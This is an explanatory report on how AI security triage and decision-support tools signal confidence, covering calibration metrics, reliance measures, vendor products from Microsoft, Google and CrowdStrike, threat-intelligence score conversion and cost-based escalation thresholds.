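# Implicit confidence cues and explicit probabilities in AI security and decision-support tools

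## Confidence, calibration and reliance

Many AI tools advise a person who makes the final decision. A program proposes a diagnosis or flags a suspicious email, and a doctor or office worker accepts, checks or overrides the result. Because some results are wrong, the person has to judge how much to trust each one, and the interface influences that judgement whether or not its designers intended it to. Some interfaces show a probability. Others leave the user to infer confidence from the wording, the colour, the position on the screen or the tool's earlier verdicts. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and machine learning study which of these signals people act on and whether doing so improves their decisions.

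A security operations centre (SOC) monitors an organisation's systems and investigates security alerts. Its analysts spend much of their day on alert triage, which means deciding which alerts to investigate, escalate or dismiss, and in what order. Suppose an analyst opens an alert about a server that has begun sending data to an unfamiliar address. An AI tool has returned the verdict "true positive", meaning a real attack, with an internal estimate of 0.6 that the verdict is right. The interface could print "60%" beside the verdict, write "I'm not sure, but this looks like an attack", put the verdict in a red banner across the top of the screen, or show the bare verdict, which happens to be the fifth "true positive" in a row that morning. The verdict and the estimate are the same in all four versions, but the first two encourage the analyst to check the verdict and the last two may not.

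*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes a triage system in which a language model gives the final verdict on each alert, with a numerical confidence. A "true positive" verdict sends the alert to an analyst, while a "false positive" verdict closes it, possibly without any further human review. The prompt tells the model to reserve scores of 0.8 and above for verdicts that the evidence directly supports. This instruction influences the scores, but only comparing them with actual outcomes can show whether verdicts scored 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time.

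### Cues, labels and probabilities

The printed percentage is an *explicit probability display*, a stated numerical chance that a recommendation is correct. The banner and the run of identical verdicts are *implicit confidence cues*, interface features that suggest how sure the system is without stating it. The hedge, a phrase that weakens a claim, is closer to a borderline case because "I'm not sure" does admit doubt. It still counts as a cue here because it doesn't specify a level of confidence, so the reader has to supply one. USC Information Sciences Institute's *When Probably Isn't Enough* notes that most listeners turn a word such as "likely" into a rough percentage without thinking about it.

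Under this definition, a cue can be implicit whether or not the designer intended its effect. An older survey of trust in autonomous systems, *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), treated as implicit only those signals that nobody had designed to influence trust. A red banner is usually deliberate, but it counts as implicit here because the analyst still has to guess what it implies about the odds.

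*Categorical confidence labels*, such as high, medium or low, fall between cues and probabilities. They state a level without giving a number. Their meaning depends on cut-off points, which the product team has to choose, as Google PAIR notes in *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of its design guidebook. Researchers also disagree about where those points fall. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) found that one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another had treated it as medium.

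A "high confidence" label is an explicit signal, but how often it appears is also a cue. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, Malamas and Koutras observed participants using an AI triage tool in simulated SOC scenarios. The phrasing of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts both changed how much participants relied on the tool.

### Confidence, severity and overall accuracy

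Users easily confuse three quantities: the chance that a particular verdict is right, the harm if the threat is real, and the tool's accuracy across all its verdicts. For example, an analyst may take a red banner to mean that the verdict is almost certainly right, when the designer meant that the threat would be serious if real.

Severity can justify a check even when confidence is high. Suppose a tool labels an alert a false positive with 0.9 confidence, and the figure is accurate, so one in ten such alerts is a real attack. If missing an attack is as bad as doing fifty unnecessary checks, closing the alert unchecked is on average as bad as doing five, so checking it is better. Closing it becomes the better choice only above 0.98. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes an interface that applies this reasoning by pairing calibrated confidence with a threshold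 based on how bad each kind of error would be. People also adjust for stakes without such an interface. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) reports that lay participants in a skin cancer screening task tended to prefer a false alarm to a missed cancer, and that their reliance on the AI varied with their own first answer.

A tool's overall accuracy is different from its confidence in a particular prediction. Google PAIR's examples for a plant-identification app include "Prediction: Poison oak (80%)" and a statement that the app categorises images with 80% confidence on average. Only the first is about the plant in front of the user. General figures can still increase reliance. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which any statement of the AI's accuracy raised reliance on it, even an accuracy of 50% on a two-way choice, which is no better than chance.

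### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of recommendations at that level that prove correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. Formally, a tool is perfectly calibrated if, for every value $p$ from 0 to 1,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

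where $\hat{Y}$ is the tool's answer, $Y$ the true answer and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence.

No finite record can test this exactly, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and few predictions share the same one. The usual approximation is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins of equal width according to their stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

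$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\text{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that were correct and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ their average stated confidence.

For example, a tool might give verdicts on twenty alerts, ten at 0.9 confidence and ten at 0.6, and get six right in each group. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first bin and zero in the second, so the ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. This average doesn't show that the whole error comes from the 0.9 bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.3. A reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin, would show the 0.9 group well below the diagonal, indicating overconfidence, and the 0.6 group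 on it.

AI models are often overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that the average confidence of a small, early image-recognition network closely matched its accuracy, while a much deeper modern network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that language models also generally overrate their own answers, whether right or wrong.

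### Calibration without targeting

The twenty alerts have another defect that the ECE does not measure. Six of the ten verdicts were right in both the 0.9 group and the 0.6 group, so the verdicts with higher confidence were no more accurate. An analyst who checked only the 0.6 alerts would have caught four errors and missed four. A confidence signal's *targeting* is how well it separates wrong recommendations from right ones. The literature also calls this discrimination, resolution or metacognitive sensitivity.

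The common measure is the area under the curve (AUC). *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) describes it as the proportion of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. An uninformative signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It combines calibration and targeting in one number, and lower is better. The table applies all three measures to a tool that gets 12 of 20 alerts right and signals its confidence in different ways.

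| Confidence shown | ECE | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on ten alerts (six right), 0.6 on ten (six right) | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.285 |
| 0.6 on every alert | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 1.00 on every right verdict, 0.99 on every wrong one | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
| 0.7 on ten alerts (seven right), 0.5 on ten (five right) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

The constant score of 0.6 comes from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026). A tool that displays its average accuracy on every alert is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help users identify errors. The scores of 1.00 for correct verdicts and 0.99 for wrong ones come from *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026). An analyst who took 99% at face value would accept every wrong verdict, but one who had worked out the pattern could catch them all. According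 to Servajean and Servajean, poor calibration leads users to misread the score, while a score with zero sensitivity contains no information.

The constant signal still has a little value. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) analyses an ideal user who follows the AI whenever its chance of being right, given its stated confidence, is at least as high as the user's own. If the AI always states 0.6 confidence, this user still gains by keeping their own answer when they feel sure of it, but only the user's own confidence determines which answers to keep.

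Li and Steyvers note that simple adjustments after training can often repair calibration, whereas better targeting typically requires changes to the model's architecture or training. The first row of the table shows the limit of such adjustments. Replacing 0.9 with 0.6 reduces the ECE to zero but leaves the AUC at 0.50, because relabeling scores cannot separate two alerts that started with the same score. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) compared real estimators and found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers.

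Using confidence to decide which answers to check also means rechecking some correct ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and had an AUC of 0.71. Cutting the errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers meant discarding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUC of 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it fell below 5% only at AUCs of 0.95 or higher. Published AUCs for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. If security verdicts behave like factual questions, which would need testing, an analyst who used confidence to find most of a tool's errors would also have to recheck a large share of its correct verdicts.

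Comparing two tools by AUC needs some care because the tool that is better at the task has more information on which to base its confidence, which may explain part of its advantage in targeting. Servajean and Servajean recommend a ratio from psychology, meta-d′ over d′, where d′ measures how well the system tells the two kinds of case apart and meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same confidence ratings. A ratio of 1 means that the confidence ratings use all the available information. The ratio helps a developer find room for improvement, but the plain AUC is more useful to an analyst, who only needs the errors marked.

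### Measuring reliance

Reliance is whether a user accepts, checks or overrides a recommendation. Trust is an attitude, which Google PAIR defines as "the willingness to take a risk based on the expectation of a benefit". A questionnaire can measure trust, but reliance has to be measured from users' decisions. Each decision has four possible outcomes, because the recommendation may be right or wrong and the user may follow it or not.

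| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

Four measures follow. The *agreement rate* is the share of all recommendations that the user's final answer matches. The *overreliance rate* is the share of wrong recommendations accepted, and the *underreliance rate* the share of right ones rejected. *Final accuracy* is the share of the user's decisions that are correct. For a tool with accuracy $a$, overreliance rate $O$ and underreliance rate $U$, and a choice between only two verdicts,

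$$\text{agreement} = a(1-U) + (1-a)\,O$$

$$\text{final accuracy} = a(1-U) + (1-a)(1-O)$$

Final accuracy may be lower when there are more than two possible answers, because a user who rejects a wrong answer can still pick another wrong one.

Agreement alone does not show that a user relied on the AI, because the user may have thought the same all along. Many experiments therefore ask people to answer first. In Li and Steyvers's study, participants watched a three-second animation of coloured dots, named the most frequent of four colours and rated their own confidence. They then saw the AI's answer with its confidence and could revise theirs. The first answers give the experimenter a baseline for each person and each case. They also make it possible to calculate what Cao and colleagues call the "switch" measure, which is how often people who first disagreed with the AI ended up agreeing with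 it. In Li and Steyvers's data, the baseline helps to show the benefit of targeting. With the AI's accuracy fixed at 0.66, people's final accuracy was 0.67 when the AI's confidence was uninformative and 0.78 when its targeting was nearly perfect, although the second group had started slightly lower.

Fregosi and colleagues used the same order with 184 participants and 20 logic puzzles, and expressed the revisions as odds. Their measure of automation bias covers cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, and divides the number who ended up wrong by the number who stayed right. A value of 0.5 would mean that one person gave up a right answer for every two who kept it. Conservatism bias covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, and divides the number who stayed wrong by the number who corrected themselves. They call confidence "calibrated" in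 an individual case when it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, which this report calls targeting.

Experiments that make people answer before seeing the AI's suggestion don't reflect how an analyst works when an alert opens with a verdict already attached. Cao and colleagues report that delaying the AI's suggestion reduces overreliance, so these experiments may understate how often the analyst would follow a wrong verdict.

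These measures also show why a rise in agreement is not in itself an improvement. If an analyst using the earlier tool, which is right on 12 of 20 alerts, accepts 10 of the right verdicts and 4 of the wrong ones, agreement and final accuracy are both 70%. If putting every verdict in a bold banner leads the analyst to accept them all, agreement rises to 100% but accuracy falls to 60%. If the analyst instead gets a signal that marks errors well, and accepts 11 right verdicts and only 2 wrong ones, agreement falls to 65% but accuracy rises to 85%.

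The banner's effect resembles what happened in the security tasks of *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), where users sided with confident AI answers even when these were wrong, and were less likely to revise their decisions in response to accurate but tentative advice. Higher trust scores would not have revealed either mistake. Google PAIR's chapter says that users should trust a system in some situations and double-check it in others, but its sample questions for testing a confidence display ask how trusting or satisfied people are, not whether they accepted a wrong recommendation. Even final accuracy is too coarse a measure for triage, because it gives the same weight to escalating a harmless alert and letting the tool close a real attack.

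## How security and decision-support tools signal confidence

Malamas and Koutras (2026), in *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, designed the cues in their simulated triage tool to resemble those of real SOC products. They write that these products often convey confidence through language, visual emphasis and consistent recommendations instead of explicit probabilities, but they cite no survey of products to support this. If they are right, most analysts work mainly from implicit cues, and few have the probability displays that researchers study.

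The makers' documentation is a partial check because it shows which signals a company intends to provide but may leave out colours and layout that an analyst would notice at once. It is therefore better evidence about explicit signals than about implicit ones.

### Three triage products

The Security Alert Triage Agent in Microsoft's Defender security platform handles phishing alerts and some cloud and identity alerts. According to Microsoft, the agent classifies each of these alerts as a true or false positive, resolves the false positives and leaves the true positives open for an analyst. A card beside the incident shows the verdict and the main incriminating evidence, and the analyst can open a diagram of the steps that led to the verdict. Microsoft mentions no confidence score or label, so the analyst has to infer from the explanation whether a verdict was borderline or clear.

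Some of the wording around the verdict suggests certainty. Microsoft tells analysts that they can prioritise incidents by "confirmed classifications", although at that point only the agent has confirmed them. Microsoft also discourages analysts from expressing doubt when they correct the agent's email verdicts, which they can do in plain language. Its examples of feedback that may fail include the remark that some emails "might be phishing", and it recommends no wording for an analyst who is only fairly sure.

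In addressing whether customers can trust the agent, Microsoft covers internal reviews, permissions and activity logs, but not how often the agent's verdicts are right. According to a post on Microsoft's Tech Community site, the phishing version escalates or resolves emails based on "severity and confidence". If that is accurate, the agent uses a confidence estimate that does not appear in the documented display.

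Google's Triage and Investigation Agent shows an explicit "confidence level" in a summary panel, alongside a disposition (true or false positive) and a written explanation, according to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*. Analysts open the panel by clicking a banner that summarises the verdict. Google Cloud does not explain how the agent arrives at the level, how often verdicts at each level are correct, or whether the level falls when data are missing.

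Google Cloud's developer reference, *REST Resource*, lists two confidence fields for the same investigation, a score from 1 to 100 and a category. It gives no rule for converting one into the other and does not define the score as a probability. The description of the panel mentions only a level, so analysts may never see the score.

The confidence level also determines which alerts an analyst sees. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* includes an example playbook, a set of automatic steps that follow an AI agent's verdict. The playbook closes false positives with high confidence and sends those with low or medium confidence to an analyst. It sends every true positive to remediation, such as isolating a computer, whatever the confidence. Under these rules, if the agent labels a real attack a high-confidence false positive, the playbook closes the alert without an analyst reviewing it.

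Google compares the agent's verdicts with those of human experts on the same alerts, which Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps alert triage and investigation* calls "verdict alignment". This comparison does not show whether high-confidence verdicts are right more often than the others.

When CrowdStrike (2025) introduced alert triage in its assistant, Charlotte AI, it listed a priority level, a classification as true or false positive and a recommended action as its outputs. A more recent CrowdStrike FAQ lists a verdict, a confidence score, a recommendation and an explanation, but does not specify whether the score appears as a number or a label. CrowdStrike's *Teaching AI to Reason Through Detection Triage* calls the score calibrated but does not report how well it matches outcomes in the product that customers use.

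The launch post also reported that Charlotte AI agreed with the company's expert analysts on more than 98% of triage decisions. The FAQ calls this "over 98% accuracy" against those decisions, although agreeing with the analysts is accurate only when they were right.

| Product | Verdict | Documented confidence signal | What the maker says it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Security Alert Triage Agent | True or false positive | None | Not applicable |
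| Google Triage and Investigation Agent | True or false positive | A level on screen; a score from 1 to 100 in the developers' interface | The AI's confidence in its assessment |
| CrowdStrike Charlotte AI | True or false positive | A score, in an unspecified form | A "calibrated" score |

Malamas and Koutras's claim that SOC tools convey confidence implicitly fits only the Microsoft agent well. Google's and CrowdStrike's tools have explicit labels or scores, so these seem to be more common than the claim suggests, although three products are too few to establish how common. Malamas and Koutras's narrower point about probabilities is better supported, because none of the three makers documents an on-screen figure that it defines as the chance that a verdict is right. Google's and CrowdStrike's tools also convey confidence implicitly, by giving an unqualified verdict with a written explanation,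 and an analyst may respond to the tone of that explanation as much as to the label.

### From a score to a label

None of the three makers explains where its "high" begins, but CrowdStrike researchers have published the procedure for an experimental system. *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models* (Khanna, Nandan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to reason in writing about Windows alerts before giving a verdict. Confidence is usually taken from the probability that the model assigns to the word "malicious" or "benign" in its verdict. This doesn't work after written reasoning, because the reasoning has already stated the conclusion and the probability is close to 1 whether the verdict is right or wrong.

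The team therefore trained a second model, the calibrator, to take the alert, the reasoning and the verdict and score from 0 to 1 whether the verdict is correct. Training was necessary because an untrained version gave scores clustered near 0.73, so no cut-off could pick out a useful high-confidence group.

To turn the scores into tiers, the researchers asked SOC analysts what precision they needed, meaning the share of verdicts above a cut-off that are right. The analysts were comfortable closing alerts automatically at 98% precision and prioritising them at 99%, so these figures became the targets for "high" confidence. The medium targets were 95% for benign verdicts and 90% for malicious ones, and the low targets were 90% and 80%. Few people would guess from the word "low" that benign verdicts above that cut-off were meant to be right 90% of the time.

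These targets apply to all the verdicts above a cut-off taken together, and the verdicts just above it can be much less reliable. The published figures imply that, for every 1,000 benign alerts in the validation data used to set the cut-offs, the system placed about 816 alerts in the high tier, of which 800 were benign. Lowering the cut-off to medium raised the total to about 888, of which 844 were benign, so only 44 of the 72 additional alerts (about 61%) were benign. If an interface labelled those 72 "medium confidence", an analyst who knew about the 95% target would trust them far too much.

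The meaning of a label can also change over time. Precision for high-confidence benign verdicts fell from 98.0% on two weeks of validation data to 90.8% on test data from the following week, close to the level intended for low-confidence verdicts. As a result, about 9% of the alerts the system would have closed were malicious, up from 2%. Precision for high-confidence malicious verdicts barely changed, at 98.9%. A simpler model without written reasoning kept its precision for high-confidence benign verdicts at 98.3%, but it identified only 21.8% of benign alerts with high confidence, compared with 64.8% for the new system.

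Khanna and colleagues report the fall and recommend regular recalibration. CrowdStrike's post about the research does not mention the fall. The post's results table lists the test-week results under a heading of 98% precision for false positives, but that was the target, and the system did not achieve it that week.

### Confidence passed between tools

Analysts and their tools also rely on outside information, such as lists of hostile internet addresses, which can come with a confidence value. A common format for sharing this information is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard maintained by the industry body OASIS. In 2017, Sarah Kelley of the Center for Internet Security circulated a committee proposal for the STIX confidence field. The field would hold an optional whole number from 0 to 100 showing how confident the producer was that its data were correct. Producers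 who used another scale would have to convert their values using fixed tables.

One of those scales is the Admiralty scale, which grades a piece of intelligence from 1 ("confirmed by other sources") to 5 ("improbable"), with 6 for information that can't be judged. CISA's *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment* describes how the US cybersecurity agency derives confidence scores from this scale, which was designed to evaluate intelligence from human sources. These scores look like percentages but represent grades, so they are not necessarily calibrated.

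Converting a confidence score can change it. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 Observed Data SDO* describes a threat-intelligence platform that turns an incoming score into a word, then converts the word back into a number on export. The platform keeps the original score only in a stored copy that it neither uses nor exports.

| Score received | Label in the platform | Score exported |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | High | 85 |
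| 70 | High | 85 |
| 69 | Medium | 50 |
| 30 | Medium | 50 |
| 29 | Low | 15 |

After conversion, scores of 69 and 70 are 35 points apart, while all scores from 70 to 100 are identical. If the next organisation automatically blocks any address with a score of at least 80, it will block one that the original producer scored at 70. According to EclecticIQ, the conversion follows the tables in the STIX standard, so the distortion comes from the standard's method rather than a fault in the platform.

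Sending the exported score back through the same table does not change it further, because 85 becomes "high" and then 85 again, but converting it to a different scale can distort it more. In the conversion that dogesec, a threat-intelligence company, reproduces from a STIX software library, the Admiralty grade "probably true" becomes 70 and "confirmed by other sources" becomes 90. If a producer graded a report "probably true", EclecticIQ's platform would receive 70, show "high" and export 85. A third tool that chose the nearest Admiralty grade would then display "confirmed by other sources", although no other source had confirmed the report. A participant in an OASIS mailing list raised this kind of problem in 2016, before the field existed. He also warned that "low" in one product could appear as "none" in another that divided the scale differently.

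### Severity, priority and confidence

Severity, priority and confidence tend to have a few ordered levels, and product teams label them with the same few words. In Palo Alto Networks' connector for Chronicle, Google's security platform, customers choose a "confidence score" threshold from a list running from "unknown severity" through "informational" and "low" to "high". Google Cloud asks analysts to focus their feedback on its triage agent's "severity verdict", although the verdict it describes is whether an alert is a true or false positive.

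Using the same words for severity and confidence is especially confusing when the verdict is benign. Khanna and colleagues describe an alert for process injection, a technique in which an attacker runs code inside a legitimate program. The alert concerned PowerPoint, which an ordinary Windows service had started normally. The classifier judged the alert benign, and the calibrator scored that verdict at 0.99. An interface could reasonably mark such an alert "high" for the severity of the suspected technique and "high" for confidence that the activity was benign. If both labels were red, the confidence label would draw attention to one of the alerts that least needed it.

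Combining severity and confidence in a single priority score hides the difference between them. If a tool ranks alerts by multiplying severity by the chance that the threat is real, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a severe but doubtful alert (0.9 × 0.5) and a moderate but almost certain one (0.5 × 0.9) both score 0.45. The first calls for more evidence and the second for a routine fix, but an analyst cannot tell them apart from the ranking alone. Some records have no confidence field, such as Google Cloud's *Investigation* record, which holds the state of an investigation into a security finding and has fields for verdict, severity, priority and risk.

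None of these makers reports testing whether analysts actually mistake one quantity for another. The shared vocabulary shows only that the mistake would be easy to make.

### What design guidance recommends

Google PAIR advises teams to decide first whether to show confidence. They might leave it out if it would not affect the user's decision, or if a misleadingly high value could lead people to accept a result blindly. PAIR's guidebook gives 85.8% versus 87% as an example of needless detail, since it is unclear what a user should do differently at each value.

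If closing an alert unchecked is the better choice only above 98% confidence, a single "high" label for both 97% and 99% would hide whether the analyst should check the alert or close it. A label is as useful as a number for that decision if its cut-off sits where the action changes and the label stays accurate. Khanna and colleagues followed this approach to setting a cut-off when they asked analysts what precision would justify closing an alert, but the drop to 90.8% shows how quickly such a label can become misleading.

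PAIR considers percentages risky because they require users to understand probability, and novices may not know whether 80% is high or low for the task. SOC analysts know security but may not be practised with probabilities. For confidence categories, PAIR recommends stating what the user should do at each level. Google's example playbook sets an action for the software at each level, but the description of the analyst's panel includes no such guidance for the analyst.

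PAIR suggests showing several possible answers when confidence is low, which prompts people to use their own judgement. A list of alternatives adds little when there are only two verdicts, but a triage tool could list competing explanations instead. For the server sending data to an unfamiliar address, these might be data theft, a new backup service and a misconfigured program.

*Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) reviews guidelines from several companies, including Apple. Apple's guidance suggests ordering results so that the order implies confidence, and it favours meaningful categories over raw scores. Ordering by confidence suits photographs or search results better than alert queues, where analysts need the most urgent alerts first and the order therefore cannot also show confidence.

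Zhao and Xu add that a system should communicate when a recommendation is uncertain or rests on incomplete data. PAIR's example is a running app that warns evening users that its routes don't account for street lighting. The equivalent in a SOC would be a note that the agent had no login records for the affected server. An analyst would know from that note what to check next, but couldn't learn this from "60%" or "medium".

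## The case for showing a probability

An analyst who reads that the agent had no login records still doesn't know whether the alert is worth checking. The argument for numerical displays is that a probability can settle this, unlike words or colours. A team can compare stated probabilities with what later happened, and can choose between actions by weighing the probability against how bad each kind of mistake would be.

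### Checking the number against outcomes

Suppose a tool displays "10% chance of a real attack" on 500 alerts, and investigators later find that 100 of them were attacks. The figure should have been 20%, and the team can correct it by showing 20% whenever the model produces 10%. If the tool had written "probably benign" on the same alerts, the team could still count how many were attacks, as long as the tool always used the same phrase. But the team would have no stated probability to compare with the count, and nobody could call the label wrong, because "probably benign" fits an 80% chance of being benign as well as a 90% chance.

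Although the label "high" had stayed the same, the CrowdStrike researchers could detect that the precision of their high-confidence benign verdicts had fallen by comparing it with a numerical target.

These checks require knowing which alerts were attacks, and a team that closes an alert without investigating it rarely finds out. To test low probabilities, the team would have to investigate a large random sample of the alerts it would otherwise close. If 200 alerts each have a 2% chance of being an attack, the expected number of attacks is four, but two or six would be unremarkable, so a sample of that size cannot reliably distinguish a true rate of 2% from one of 3%.

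### From a probability to a decision

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle for acting on a probability, which is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost. In triage, let $p$ be the probability that an alert is a real attack, $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing an attack (a false negative) and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a needless investigation (a false positive). Closing the alert is a mistake with probability $p$, so its expected cost is $p \cdot C_{FN}$. Escalating it is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p) \cdot C_{FP}$. Escalating is better when

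$$p \cdot C_{FN} > (1-p) \cdot C_{FP}$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

If a missed attack costs 50 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 1/51, or about 2%, chance of an attack. For an alert with a 10% chance, closing it has an expected cost of 0.1 × 50 = 5 and escalating it has an expected cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the analyst should escalate. Described in words, the same alert would be "probably benign". That is accurate, since nine in ten such alerts are benign, but many readers would take it as a reason to close the alert. The phrase doesn't show whether the chance of an attack is above 2%, which is what the analyst needs to know.

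This is equivalent to the 98% threshold in the earlier example, because a false-positive verdict with 98% confidence leaves a 2% chance of an attack. A display therefore has to make clear what its percentage refers to. "False positive, 90%" and "10% chance of attack" mean the same thing, but only the second can be used in the rule without conversion.

The threshold depends on the costs, and the same alert can call for different actions on different machines.

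| A missed attack costs | Escalate above | Alert with a 10% chance of attack |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a false alarm | 50% | Close |
| 5 times as much | 16.7% | Close |
| 10 times as much | 9.1% | Escalate |
| 20 times as much | 4.8% | Escalate |
| 50 times as much | 2.0% | Escalate |

A company might use a factor of 5 for a test machine and 50 for its payroll server. A label with a single cut-off can't fit both, but with a probability the company can apply whatever threshold suits each machine.

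An analyst can also update a probability with evidence the tool lacked. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose the analyst learns that someone installed a backup service on the server last week, and that such an installation is four times as common among false alarms of this kind as among real attacks. The odds become 1 to 36, or about 2.7%, which is still above the 2% threshold. If it were ten times as common among false alarms, the odds would be 1 to 90, or about 1.1%, and the analyst could close the alert. The analyst could not do this calculation if the tool had shown only "probably benign."

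Probabilities can also be added across alerts. If missing an attack is 50 times as bad as investigating a false alarm, closing 1,000 alerts that each have a 1% chance of being an attack is the right choice, but a manager can see that it means missing about ten attacks.

The rule depends on the cost of a missed attack, which few organisations know. A rough ratio of that cost to the cost of a false alarm may be enough, since the 10% alert calls for escalation at every ratio above 9 to 1. A threshold of 2% may also send analysts more alerts than they can investigate. Each needless investigation then costs more, because it displaces another one, and the threshold should rise. If the cost of a false alarm rose from 1 to 5 while a missed attack still cost 50, the threshold would go from 2% to 9.1%.

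### A simulation on intrusion data

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (January 2026), Chowdhury and Tanvir apply this rule to UNSW-NB15, a public collection of network traffic records for testing intrusion detectors. They treat each record as an alert and score it with two standard classifiers, logistic regression and a random forest. They give a missed attack a weight of 10 and a false alarm a weight of 1, which puts the threshold at 1/11, or about 9.1%.

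The study compares three interfaces in a simulation, with no human analysts. The first shows only the classifier's verdict, the second adds its raw confidence, and the third shows calibrated confidence, an uncertainty category and a recommendation based on the cost threshold. The simulation represents the analyst using each interface by a fixed cut-off, which is 0.5 for the bare verdict, 0.7 for raw confidence and 0.0909 for the third interface.

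| Classifier | Interface | Cut-off | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Verdict only | 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Raw confidence | 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Calibrated, with cost threshold | 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Verdict only | 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
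| Random forest | Raw confidence | 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Calibrated, with cost threshold | 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Compared with the bare verdict, the third interface cut the total cost by a factor of about 6 for logistic regression and 15 for the random forest, but raised false alarms by roughly half. The advantage held at cost ratios from 5:1 to 20:1.

These figures show how much harm the wrong cut-off can do, but not how people respond to a display, because the cut-offs were assumed. Chowdhury and Tanvir chose 0.7 to represent analysts who escalate only when the displayed confidence is high, and that choice produced the harm they attribute to raw confidence. The harm is clear only for logistic regression, where missed attacks rose by 37%. The random forest missed 109 more attacks, but its total cost fell slightly.

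The interface also escalates any alert whose calibrated probability lies between 0.45 and 0.55. This safeguard can't have affected the results, because those probabilities are already far above the threshold of 0.0909.

A more basic objection is that if a fixed threshold produces the gain, software could apply it without showing anyone a probability. The case for a display depends on the analyst having something to add, such as the news about the backup service or a better idea of how much the server matters. Chowdhury and Tanvir planned an experiment that could test this, with 25 security students and 15 practitioners triaging the same alerts on all three interfaces. They left it for future work, citing limited resources and the need for ethics approval.

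### What people do with a confidence score

An early, widely cited experiment found that people responded to such a display but did not make better decisions as a result. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Workers earned five cents for each correct prediction and lost two cents for each wrong one. Half of them also saw a message stating how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar individuals. The researchers had confirmed that these figures closely matched the model's actual accuracy.

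Participants trusted the model more when its score was higher, even in a version where they had to choose whether to hand over the decision without seeing the model's prediction. But their final decisions did not become more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the participants knew. A low confidence score helps only if the person can do better than the model on that case. The participants saw the same facts as the model, such as age, occupation and years of education, and the statistics that helped them interpret these facts came from the model's training data. A person who was hard for the model to classify was therefore likely to be hard for them too. If the model and the participant would each be right on 60 of 100 doubtful cases, replacing the model's answers with the participant's doesn't improve accuracy. In one version, the researchers withheld marital status from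 the model and told participants that they had this extra information, but the change lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%.

In the census task, participants who saw a low score could only choose between the model's guess and their own. In triage, an analyst who sees a 10% chance of attack can open the login records or call the server's owner, and so get information the model never had. The escalation rule is for deciding whether to investigate further, which participants in the experiment could not do. The result is still a warning for teams whose analysts have no time to investigate, or no access to data beyond what the tool has already read.

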